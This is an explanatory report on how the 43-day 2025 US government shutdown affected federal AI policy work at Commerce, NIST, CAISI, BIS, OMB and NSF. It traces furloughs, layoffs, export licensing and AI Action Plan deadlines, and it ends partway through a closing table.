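# The 2025 US government shutdown and its effect on federal AI policy work

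## What was the shutdown, and what federal AI work was under way when it began?

From 1 October to 12 November 2025, most US federal agencies had no money for their ordinary work because Congress had not passed the annual laws that fund it. This is called a government shutdown or, in legal terms, a lapse in appropriations. Agencies furloughed about 900,000 employees, putting them on temporary unpaid leave. On 23 July, the White House had published a national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, and President Trump had signed three executive orders to accompany it. When the shutdown began, the Commerce Department and two White House offices were partway through tasks from these documents, and some of the tasks had deadlines.

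### How a lapse works

Congress funds most federal agencies through 12 appropriations bills, and much of the money is available for only one fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. If a new bill isn't ready by then, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends existing funding to a set date. If Congress passes neither for an agency, that agency's annual funding lapses on 1 October.

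When its funding lapses, a federal agency generally may not ask staff to keep working and wait for their wages, because of the Antideficiency Act, a group of statutes whose oldest parts date from 1870. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, traces shutdowns to four of the Act's provisions. The first bars officials from committing the government to a payment "before an appropriation is made unless authorized by law". An employee who works a day earns a day's pay, so a manager who lets that employee work has made such a commitment. The second bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, so staff generally cannot work for free either and must be furloughed. Under the other two, officials who break the Act face discipline, and wilful offenders risk a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison, though the Justice Department has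 apparently never prosecuted anyone for it.

Agencies once read the Act less strictly. According to a longer Congressional Research Service report from May 2026, before 1980 they put off hiring, grants and travel when funding ran out, but kept their staff at work and relied on Congress to approve the spending afterwards. Then the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, and the Attorney General each concluded that the law required agencies to close, though the Comptroller General doubted that Congress wanted this.

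Some work continues during a lapse in appropriations because Congress has given it funds that last several years or never expire, and any money left on 1 October can still be spent. Lawyers call this work exempt. An agency can use the leftover money for an expense only if the expense is reasonably connected to the purpose for which Congress provided the funds, no other law forbids it, and no more specific appropriation exists for it. This test leaves some room for interpretation. In mid-October 2025 Trump ordered the Defense Department to pay the armed forces from any remaining funds with a logical link to military pay, and the department reportedly used balances meant for research and development. The Congressional Research Service judged that part of the legal argument for this appeared to be new.

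The exemption mattered most for AI policy at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown*, Zhang (2025) reported on the first day of the shutdown that NIST could keep funding semiconductor research with money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing. Commerce's contingency plan also allowed some work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests AI models, to be funded this way.

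Other work goes on without any money behind it, because the law lets the agency run up the wage bill anyway. This is excepted work, and the staff who do it must report for duty and wait for their pay. The Office of Management and Budget's *Section 124—Agency Operations in the Absence of Appropriations* (2025) gives agencies four possible grounds:

- A statute or court order expressly authorises the spending.
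- Other lawful work would fail, or suffer badly, without the function.
- A halt would imminently threaten human life or property.
- The President needs the function to carry out his constitutional duties.

These grounds are narrower than they look. The Congressional Research Service points out that a statute ordering an agency to perform a task does not by itself entitle the agency to perform it during a lapse in funding. Congress's audit office also generally rejects the second ground, on which the executive branch relies. The limits of the fourth are hard to define, and it could matter a good deal for offices that serve the President directly, such as the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates the AI Action Plan. Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech*, from early October, reported that OSTP had published no contingency plan and that a spokesperson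 said only that it was "continuing to execute" the President's AI plan.

Agency heads and their lawyers decide in advance which employees would keep working during a funding lapse and which would be furloughed. Every agency must keep a contingency plan on file with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies on spending. The plan must state how many people the agency employs, how many it would furlough and how many it would keep working on each legal ground. It covers the first five days of a lapse and any changes if the lapse lasts longer. Agencies are not supposed to depart from the plan during a lapse.

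### Forty-three days

The 2025 shutdown resulted from a dispute over health-insurance subsidies, unrelated to AI. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress but needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats withheld theirs because the Republican continuing resolution did not extend expanded subsidies that were about to expire. The House passed the resolution on 19 September, and the Senate rejected it the same day. The Senate rejected it again on 30 September, hours before the deadline, and repeatedly through October. It had failed 14 times by the time the Senate passed a revised bill on 10 November. The House passed the revised bill on 12 November, and Trump signed it that day.

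The shutdown is usually said to have lasted 43 days, which includes both the first day and the last; the Congressional Research Service counts 42 full days. The previous record was 35 days, in the winter of 2018–19, when some departments already had full-year funding. When the 2025 shutdown began in October, Congress had enacted none of the 12 annual appropriations bills, so every agency that depended on annual funding lost it at once.

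The law of 12 November funded the Agriculture Department, veterans' programmes, military construction and Congress for a full year. Most other agencies got a continuing resolution that ran to 30 January 2026. Commerce was among them because a Senate attempt to pass its annual bill in the summer had faltered over objections from Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. When Commerce staff returned to work, their department had guaranteed funding for about eleven weeks.

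### The AI Action Plan and its three orders

The AI Action Plan is a list of recommended federal actions under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure (chiefly data centres and the electricity to run them), and international diplomacy and security. The law firm Katten counted over 90 recommendations, while *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103. Many recommendations name a lead agency, but few include a date. Most of the firm deadlines came from the executive orders.

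In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to establish an American AI Exports Program. The program is meant to sell other countries complete AI systems, including chips, cloud services, data, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose these packages and name the countries they want to sell to. After consulting other departments, Commerce chooses which packages get priority access to federal loans, guarantees and other financing. The order sets no date for the call for proposals, but companies must respond within 90 days of it. The International Trade Administration (ITA) took on the work within Commerce.

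Under the second order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if the models meet principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. OMB had 120 days to write guidance on applying these principles. Vendors could meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing information such as the standing instructions they give a model. New contracts would have to require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency ended the contract because the vendor had broken its terms.

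The last of the three, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Commerce Department to work with OSTP on financial support for large data-centre projects, but set no deadline for this work. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army 180 days for a set of permitting tasks. That period ended on 19 January 2026, well after the shutdown ended.

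Apart from the orders, the plan gave work to the same few agencies. OSTP had led the drafting and was to oversee the result, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, also puts OSTP in charge of a new national strategy for AI research and a request for information (a public notice asking for comments) on federal rules that hinder AI. OMB was to work with all agencies to revise or repeal such rules, and to make sure that agencies considered a state's AI regulation when awarding discretionary money.

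While ITA promoted American AI abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, was to keep advanced chips away from rivals. The plan called for stricter enforcement of existing chip controls and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. It also proposed exploring ways to verify the location of exported AI chips. Onni Aarne, a consultant at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that had championed location verification, warned that BIS would need a bigger budget from Congress to act on the results.

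NIST's assignments were mostly technical. It was to develop methods for measuring AI systems and bring companies and researchers together to work on national standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. Its one political assignment was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

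CAISI had the longest list of tasks for its size. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. He told it to evaluate American and foreign models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and to sign voluntary agreements with developers. The plan then added studying Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, joining a military research programme on how models work internally, and holding meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year.

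### The dates that fell in or near the lapse

Three AI deadlines fell during the shutdown or just after it. The last column shows how much of each task's allotted time fell during the shutdown.

| Deadline | What was due | Who had to act | Where the date came from | Days inside the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | American AI Exports Program | Commerce, consulting the State Department and OSTP | Exports order | 21 of 90 |
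| 27 October 2025, 11:59 p.m. Eastern | Comments on federal rules that hinder AI | The public, writing to OSTP | OSTP notice of 26 September | 27 of 31 |
| 20 November 2025 | Guidance on buying language models | OMB | Order on "woke AI" | 43 of 120 |

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked companies, researchers and state governments which rules, such as safety standards written for human drivers, fit AI badly because they assume a human decision-maker. The October comment deadline applied to the public, not to officials, and anyone could respond through a federal website. A lapse in funding could delay the next step, when government staff read the responses.

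The two dates in the orders were less binding than they appear. All three July orders carry a clause that makes them "subject to the availability of appropriations", and another under which nobody can go to court to enforce them. An agency that ran late during a lapse in appropriations could cite the first clause, and no outsider could compel it to hurry. Missing either date could still delay later steps. Companies' time to submit export packages would start only with Commerce's call for proposals, and agencies had 90 days from the date of OMB's guidance to adopt their own purchasing procedures. OMB issued that guidance on 11 December, as Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported, so the agencies' 90 days began three weeks later than the order had envisaged.

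### How NIST and CAISI stood before October

Press accounts conflict on the state of the AI centre before the lapse. Axios reported in early October that "many employees" of the AI centre and of the CHIPS office "were let go earlier this year". If so, the centre had already lost much of its staff when the shutdown began.

In February 2025, the new administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, mostly recent hires with weak job protection. NIST then employed roughly 3,400 people, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Scoop* of that month reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 of them and described the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, as "gutted". The forecast was plausible because the institute was young and had just lost its leader. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), which gave a similar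 figure of about 500, added that officials had not settled the final scope. Later in February, Axios reported that technical staff might be spared, including the institute's employees, all of whom had technical expertise.

The actual cut, on 3 March, was far smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2 per cent of its workforce. Axios (2025) reported the next day that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Given the February description of the institute, that would mean it lost nobody in this round.

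Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) confirms both numbers but makes the inference slightly less certain. It reports that NIST hired the 42 under the CHIPS Act, which allowed the agency to recruit scientists and engineers, so some of them may have been technical staff after all. A dismissed employee told the outlet that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone.

On this evidence, the February report that technical staff might be spared was closer to the truth, at least for dismissals. The October sentence fits the CHIPS office, but for the AI centre it gives no number or date and conflicts with the same outlet's March report. The centre may well have shrunk in other ways, such as through resignations like its leader's, and a reporter might loosely describe everyone who left as "let go". None of these accounts gives a headcount for the centre before or after the reported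 dismissals.

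## What stopped at Commerce, NIST and CAISI, and what kept running?

The Commerce Department had nearly 43,000 employees when the shutdown began, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *How The US Government Shutdown Impacts Tech Oversight*. Its September 2025 contingency plan called for furloughing about 81 per cent of them, or 34,711 people according to Bloomberg Law's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025). NIST would keep a larger share of its staff. On the eve of the shutdown, Friedman (2025) reported in *Shutdown plans* that NIST would go from 3,426 employees to 1,183, or about a third.

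### Who stayed at work

The department-wide figure probably overstates how many people stopped working. Clark Hill's *How does the Federal Government shutdown impact international trade?* (2025), a law firm's summary of the agencies' plans, lists most Patent and Trademark Office staff among those to be furloughed. But the office is funded by fees, and it stayed open on its reserves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Lays Off Staff as Government Shutdown Begins* (2025). If all of its roughly 13,000 employees kept working, Commerce cannot have furloughed 34,711 of its 43,000 employees.

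It is only partly clear who made up the 1,183 at NIST. The semiconductor offices kept running on CHIPS Act money. Zhang reported that science agencies in general also kept some people on without pay to look after research equipment. Neither job has much to do with AI standards. Most NIST research was to stop, and the agency's assignments from the AI Action Plan, such as revising the AI Risk Management Framework, presumably stopped too unless they had separate funding.

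Clark Hill's list of functions continuing at the International Trade Administration (ITA) includes support for trade negotiations, overseas work and a data-privacy agreement with the European Union, but not the American AI Exports Program.

The furloughs continued past the first month of the shutdown. In a letter dated 30 October, the Department of Commerce (2025) furloughed employees from the next day and said it did not expect the furlough to last more than 30 days. Congress ended the shutdown on 12 November.

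### The sentence on CAISI

The plan had a separate sentence for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios quoted it as saying that "certain activities" of the centre that were "funded through means other than annual appropriations may continue". This suggests that officials knew the centre had some money from outside the annual budget. But the sentence does not identify the activities or the source of the money, and the word "may" does not show whether any of the work continued.

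Commerce also based the permission on funding rather than urgency, and in that sentence, at least, it did not class the testing of AI models as excepted work. Work at the centre that the other funds did not cover had to stop unless a separate exception applied.

The amount is hard to estimate. Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025), sent to the House in May, stated that NIST could use up to $10 million a year for the centre. The letter cites the appropriations committees for this, so the money probably came from the annual budget that lapsed. NIST also could not freely add money from elsewhere. In a September memo about the coming lapse, OMB (2025) told agencies not to "repurpose" leftover balances in their plans, and to ask it for any exception.

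CAISI's publications don't show whether anyone there was working during the shutdown. On 30 September, the last day of funding, the centre released an evaluation that the AI Action Plan had asked for. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Both the testing and the release took place before funding lapsed.

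CAISI may have begun testing Kimi K2 Thinking during the shutdown. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 6 November, while the government was still closed, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* dates the testing only to "November 2025". The shutdown covered the first seven of the 25 days from the model's release to the end of the month. NIST published the results on 12 December. They include download figures from a month after the release, so staff were still adding to them in December. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but less capable than the leading American ones.

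Staff may have begun testing Kimi before 12 November, but nothing in the evaluation shows that they did. CAISI finished one report before the lapse and published another a month after it ended. That timing is equally consistent with the centre closing completely and with a few people testing models throughout. How many CAISI staff worked during the shutdown, and on what, remains unknown.

### Export controls without ordinary licensing

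The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept enforcing export controls but stopped most of its licensing. According to a Department of Commerce (2025) notice, BIS and the International Trade Administration had halted operations unrelated to national security. BIS would generally stop processing licence applications and product classification requests, which exporters file to learn which controls apply to their goods. International Trade Insights (2025), a law firm's blog, reported that BIS would still review only "emergency" applications. Enforcement staff kept checking how foreign buyers used American goods. They could also open new cases, according to Thompson Hine's *Status of Trade-Related Agency Operations During Government Shutdown* (2025).

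Some rule-making also continued. The plan allowed BIS to draft regulations in support of American and allied military activity. In October, when the government was closed all month, the bureau added 29 names to its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

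The limits on licensing seem to have loosened a little as the weeks passed. On 20 October, *Member Alert* (2025), from the firearms industry's trade association NSSF, reported that BIS was accepting applications, processing only emergencies and trying to restart ordinary licensing, which required new staffing guidance and clearance from OMB. By 31 October, according to Miller's *BIS Provides Priority Processing for SNAP-R During Shutdown* (2025), exporters could request priority by adding a short justification to the application and sending an email. The licence had to be urgently needed for national security or for the safety of life and property. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* gives the example of exports that support American or allied military operations. A shipment of AI chips to a commercial data centre abroad would meet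 these criteria less clearly.

NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg story of 10 October, reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies operating in the United Arab Emirates. These were the first Nvidia AI chip licences for the country since Trump took office. BIS had issued them "recently", which could mean before or after the shutdown began on 1 October, so they can't be counted as work done during it.

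On 19 November, a week after the government reopened, Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to the Emirati company G42 and Humain of Saudi Arabia (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The October story suggests reasons other than the shutdown for the wait, at least in G42's case. The timing of further licences depended partly on Emirati investment in the United States, and some American officials thought the deal's security conditions were too vague.

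BIS processed about 25 per cent fewer licences across all industries in 2025 than the year before, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation published in Transport Topics. A person familiar with the bureau's operations attributed the drop partly to the shutdown and partly to a 15 per cent fall in applications. Together, these could explain the whole drop. The shutdown lasted 43 days, or about 12 per cent of the year, and losing 12 per cent of the working time on top of 15 per cent of the applications would reduce output by about a quarter. This assumes that licensing stopped entirely during the shutdown and that staff made up none of the lost work by the end of December.

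It also leaves out problems that began much earlier. Other people told Bloomberg about a months-long licensing pause in early 2025, senior officials who insisted on reviewing nearly every licence, and turnover of almost 20 per cent among rule-making and licensing staff. The person familiar with operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. Chip companies' licences for exports to allied countries took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, compared with an average of 38 days for all the bureau's licences two years before. Miller & Chevalier name the shutdown as one of several causes of slower licensing, along with staff turnover. The shutdown made an existing backlog worse, probably by a good deal.

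### The layoffs

Furloughed staff could expect to come back, but OMB's September memo raised the possibility that agencies would use the lapse to dismiss people permanently through reductions in force. According to Zhang, the memo told agencies to consider this for programmes that had no other funding and were "not consistent with the president's priorities". None of the science agencies' contingency plans mentioned layoffs. Two federal unions sued on 30 September, before any notices had gone out.

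The patent office dismissed about 1 per cent of its staff the next morning. The main round followed on 10 October, when OMB's director, Russell Vought, announced that the layoffs had begun. The same day, OMB official Stephen Billy told the court that agencies had sent OMB varied responses, some before the lapse (*Declaration of Stephen Billy in Support of Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion*, 2025). AIP's *The Week of Oct 13, 2025* (2025), a science-policy newsletter, reported about 315 layoff notices at Commerce, citing the administration's filing.

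Two more figures appeared within a week. Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* cited an OMB filing that put the Commerce layoffs at about 600, and a Commerce official who put them closer to 440 and could not explain the difference. A sworn statement for the department, *Supplemental Declaration of Crystal Taylor*, probably explains it. Between 1 and 15 October, Taylor said, Commerce sent 159 people a "general" notice, which warned that they might lose their jobs and promised a specific notice if they did. Adding those 159 to the 440 gives 599. The earlier figure of 315 looks like an incomplete early count. According to the court's later *PI Order*, the government had to correct other numbers from the same filing and blamed "data discrepancies".

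For AI policy, which jobs were cut matters more than how many. RCRC's *Agency by Agency Reductions in Force* (2025), a memo from a Californian association of rural counties, has layoff figures for the patent office and the Minority Business Development Agency. Bloomberg Government's *Census Bureau Hit With Layoffs as 100 Get Notices in Shutdown* (2025) describes the affected jobs at the Census Bureau.

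| Part of Commerce | People given notices | Known posts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent and Trademark Office | 126 | Communications, public engagement, patents unit | RCRC; Bloomberg Law |
| Census Bureau | 102 | Call centre in Tucson, Arizona | Taylor; Bloomberg Government |
| NIST | Fewer than 40 | Manufacturing Extension Partnership, Baldrige programme | Axios |
| Minority Business Development Agency | About 24 | Not specified | RCRC |
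| BIS | Not specified | Outreach to Silicon Valley, answers to compliance questions | Axios |

These numbers come to fewer than 300, so roughly 150 of the 440 are unaccounted for. Some of them may have worked at BIS. In a letter of 15 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the bureau, asked Lutnick how many staff each BIS office had before and after the layoffs, and which legal duties the bureau could still carry out (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

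### What the court and Congress did

On the day of Warren's letter, Judge Susan Illston of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a temporary restraining order against the layoffs. She also required agencies to list every layoff the order blocked (Justice Department, *Defendants' Notice of Filing of Agency Declarations*, 2025). A preliminary injunction followed.

Her first order protected only employees whom the suing unions represented, and agencies relied on that limit. *Treasury, HHS Say Court's Firing Pause Doesn't Apply to Them* (Poritz, 2025) reports that the Interior Department planned to go ahead with layoffs and spare only those employees. Taylor told the court that only two of the Commerce bureaus that had issued layoff notices had staff represented by the plaintiffs, and that one of them was the Census Bureau. Commerce later posted on its website that a court had postponed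 the layoffs at the Census Bureau, the patent office and the minority business agency. The post mentions neither NIST nor BIS, so the litigation may never have protected the people dismissed there.

The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November covered employees whether or not they belonged to a union. It cancelled the layoffs that agencies had made since 1 October, restored the employees to their previous status with back pay, and barred new layoffs until 30 January 2026. The government then reported to the court that Commerce had withdrawn the notices covered by Illston's orders. The law applied equally to NIST and BIS, but that report does not show how many of their employees returned. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had predicted in September that courts would overturn any such firings or the administration would rehire the workers. The layoffs were reversed, but undoing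 them all took an act of Congress.

### Did the cuts threaten the AI Action Plan?

Sources close to Commerce told Axios in mid-October that the layoffs put the President's AI goals at risk because the department would lose experienced staff it needed to carry out his orders. The known layoffs give this claim only limited support. They included call-centre workers at the Census Bureau, who had no part in AI policy. Axios counted the patent office among the agencies central to the President's AI plan, but some of the staff dismissed there worked in communications and public engagement.

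The cuts at NIST hit two programmes that Trump's budget had already proposed to abolish. One helps small manufacturers with technology and cybersecurity, and the other promotes good management in business. Axios reported no layoffs at CAISI. Carrie Hines, who heads a trade association for small manufacturers, argued that these firms can't adopt AI without the workforce and machines to use it. Her point about the spread of AI through industry is fair, but it has little bearing on standards or model testing.

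The warning has some merit for BIS, which could hardly carry out its chip-control tasks from the AI Action Plan without talking to the chip companies. On 30 September, the bureau had also published the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on its lists. Exporters now had to investigate who owned their customers, just as the bureau furloughed or dismissed people who could have answered their questions. The difficulty was short-lived because BIS suspended the rule within two months as part of a trade truce with China.

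An industry source had also told Axios that the cuts would be permanent and that contractors would take over the technical roles. The law of 12 November cancelled the October notices, so the forecast did not hold for those cuts. There is better evidence for the wider fear about lost experience, but most of it concerns people who left in other ways. Bloomberg found in April 2026 that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff. At least 13 senior officials had left the division that writes export rules and issues licences, and nine of them had worked at the bureau for a decade or more.

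## Which AI deadlines were met, and which slipped?

In early October 2025, Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* raised the possibility that the shutdown would delay the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department had to set up by 21 October. In GovCIO Media & Research's *How AI Developments Could Shake Out After Shutdown* that month, Jean-Paul Bergeaux, a technology executive at the security firm GuidePoint, expected many agency leaders to say of their deadlines, "I'm just not going to meet it", because they didn't have the people. He thought the exports deadline might be one of those missed, and that each delay would push back whatever came next. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), however, said it was "continuing to execute" the AI Action Plan.

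The Commerce Department met its October deadline. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) missed its November deadline by three weeks. The call for export proposals, which had no deadline of its own, took the longest, opening more than five months after the program's launch.

### The exports program, from launch to call

The International Trade Administration (ITA) met the executive order's deadline by announcing the program on 21 October, the last day allowed and three weeks into the shutdown. The order required Commerce only to establish the program within 90 days, and companies could not yet apply. According to the law firm Baker Botts, ITA would first ask companies for their views and then call for proposals. It would also open a website to connect American sellers with "trusted foreign buyers".

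Some ITA staff must have worked on the program during the shutdown, although Clark Hill's list of the agency's continuing functions did not include it. They may have relied on leftover funds or on the exception for the President's constitutional duties. ITA's request for information does not state a legal basis for the work.

The planned 30-day comment period could begin only once the RFI appeared in the Federal Register, and Baker Botts warned that the shutdown might delay publication. The RFI appeared there on 28 October, a week after the launch, with comments due by 28 November. The shutdown therefore delayed the program by at most a week at this step, and perhaps not at all. When ITA opened its call for proposals the following April, with Commerce operating normally, the official notice was scheduled to appear nine days later.

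On 17 November, five days after the government reopened, Commerce extended the RFI's comment period to 13 December, citing requests from industry. In its formal notice, the department said only that it considered an extension "appropriate" (Department of Commerce, 2025). The RFI drew 238 comments.

The call for proposals took more than three months longer. The Department of Commerce (2026) announced it on 16 March and opened it on 1 April, 162 days after the launch. That wait breaks down as follows:

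- 7 days from the launch to the publication of the RFI
- 46 days for comments, including the extension
- 109 days from the end of comments to the opening of the call

Only 22 of the 162 days fell within the shutdown, and all 109 days of the last stage came after it. The shutdown also covered the three weeks before the launch date, and staff may have returned to a backlog. But even if every day of the shutdown delayed the call by a day, the call would otherwise have opened on 17 February, still 119 days after the launch date. Another shutdown in early 2026 was too short to change this much. OMB's list of memoranda on the White House website includes a notice on the status of agency operations dated 30 January and one on reopening dated 3 February. Commerce's March announcement doesn't mention either shutdown.

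Designing the program probably took up much of the remaining time. In its request for information, the International Trade Administration had asked whether each consortium, or group of companies, needed a leader, how far foreign firms should take part, and whether consortia could be modular. The agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to have an American "anchor member" that submits the proposal and acts as the point of contact. Foreign firms may join, but a foreign firm may be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country.

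The rules also favour American hardware. ITA presumes that a package meets the domestic-content test if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. No company from a "country of concern" may join a consortium or subcontract for one.

Commerce dealt with the third question by creating two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium offers foreign buyers a complete AI system, from chips to applications, on a standing basis. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a single deal and supplies only what that deal requires. Commerce's March announcement covered both kinds, but ITA's April call covered only pre-set consortia and left on-demand ones to later notices.

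### Seventy-eight applications and 33 winners

Companies had until 30 June 2026 to apply, which gave them the 90 days the order specified. A week later, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reported 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to the news-agency report *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy. Bergeaux had predicted that agencies would say they lacked staff, but these officials were speaking eight months after the furloughs ended, and about an expanding workload.

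ITA had aimed to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within another 60 days. For a complete application filed on the last day, the decision was due by about 19 September. Commerce named the first successful consortia about eight weeks later, on 16 November, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Some of the decisions may still have been on time, because the 60 days started only once an application was complete and ITA could ask for clarification first. The unexpected number of applications is a more likely reason for the wait than the shutdown, which had ended a year earlier.

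Commerce chose 33 consortia, including one from the software company Salesforce. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. US commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". The chosen consortia also get faster export licence reviews and priority when Commerce refers projects to federal lenders, but they are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a buyer. The Export-Import Bank, one of these lenders, had started its own ExportAI initiative in May, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

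These 33 were the first group, so Commerce may still add some of the other applicants. It planned to open applications for on-demand consortia on 30 November 2026, eight months after the pre-set round began. By then, more than a year after the launch, the program had produced a list of approved sellers but no sales yet.

### The guidance on buying language models

The guidance on the "woke AI" order was due on 20 November 2025. OMB's director, Vought, issued it on 11 December, 21 days late, as memorandum M-26-04.

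*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the memo implementing the order's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, requires agencies to request these documents from vendors for every language model: the developer's acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, and user guides. The vendor must also provide a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

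An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot for the public, can also request the model's standing instructions, the results of tests for political bias, and details of any training done abroad or changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Contracts must make the required disclosures a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

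Agencies had to include the new terms in any request for bids issued after 11 December and add them to existing contracts where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, three weeks later than if OMB had met its deadline.

The shutdown lasted about twice as long as the delay, so it could explain all of it. OMB also had to manage the shutdown, including agencies' contingency plans and layoffs, which may have drawn senior officials away from procurement policy. But OMB gave no reason for the timing in the memo, and no official appears to have blamed the shutdown.

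There are also signs that OMB could have finished the AI guidance on time. Work on it continued that autumn, when OMB held listening sessions, though consulting with companies may have caused some of the delay. On 21 October, during the shutdown, OMB issued a memo on streamlining the review of deregulatory measures. On 21 November, shortly after the shutdown and a day after the AI guidance was due, it issued one on the government's use of drones. The AI guidance may have been harder to write than these memos, or less urgent.

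### Public comments and rule-making

OSTP's request for comments on federal rules that hinder AI closed on 27 October, apparently without an extension. Neither OSTP's notice nor the AI Action Plan set a date for officials to read the comments and decide which rules to change. It is unclear when they finished reading or which rules they revised as a result, so the length of any delay is unknown.

OMB's deregulation memo of 21 October had a similar aim, but it came out six days before the comments were due, so it can't have been a response to all of them.

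Some rule-making continued throughout the lapse. The work on export controls was linked to national security, but ITA's RFI is more surprising because it was an ordinary consultation about a trade programme, and a month's delay would not have endangered life or property. Its publication on 28 October shows that the Federal Register was not restricted to emergencies, at least for a project the President had ordered. Other agencies may have had less to publish because many of the people who write rules were on furlough.

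### New research grants

In an executive order of April 2025, Trump told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and science education, to prioritise research on AI in education. In August, the NSF awarded extra money to AI education and workforce programmes, including some run by the Education Development Center, a non-profit organisation. Sarita Pillai, a vice president there, told GovCIO Media & Research in October that an interruption in funding "would slow or halt these efforts".

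The shutdown disrupted existing grants less than Pillai feared. The National Science Foundation (NSF) kept its payment system running throughout, so universities and other grant holders could keep drawing money they had already won. They had more trouble if they needed a decision from NSF staff, such as an extension to a grant that expired during the shutdown.

New grants were delayed. After reopening, NSF told applicants to expect some delays in processing awards and said it would prioritize time-sensitive research and projects that supported students. It had postponed meetings of the outside experts who review proposals and did not plan to reschedule every meeting. For some proposals, it might instead set up a new panel or ask individual experts for reviews.

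NSF expected panels to resume three to four weeks after 13 November, between about 4 and 11 December. A panel planned for the first days of October would therefore have met about nine or ten weeks late, though the shutdown lasted six weeks, because returning staff needed time to find new dates and give reviewers their assignments. Bergeaux's point about knock-on delays fits NSF better than it does the exports program.

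NSF's guidance covers every research field and does not single out AI. AI proposals awaiting review presumably faced the same delays as the rest, but there is no figure for how many there were or how much money they involved.

### The dates compared

Of the delays below, only the one at NSF has a source that attributes it to the shutdown.

| Item | Due | Actual date | Delay | Cause stated by a source |
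|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the exports program | 21 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| Comments to OSTP on rules that hinder AI | 27 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | None known | Not applicable |
| Publication of the exports RFI | No fixed date | 28 October 2025 | 7 days after launch | None; Baker Botts had warned that the shutdown might delay it |
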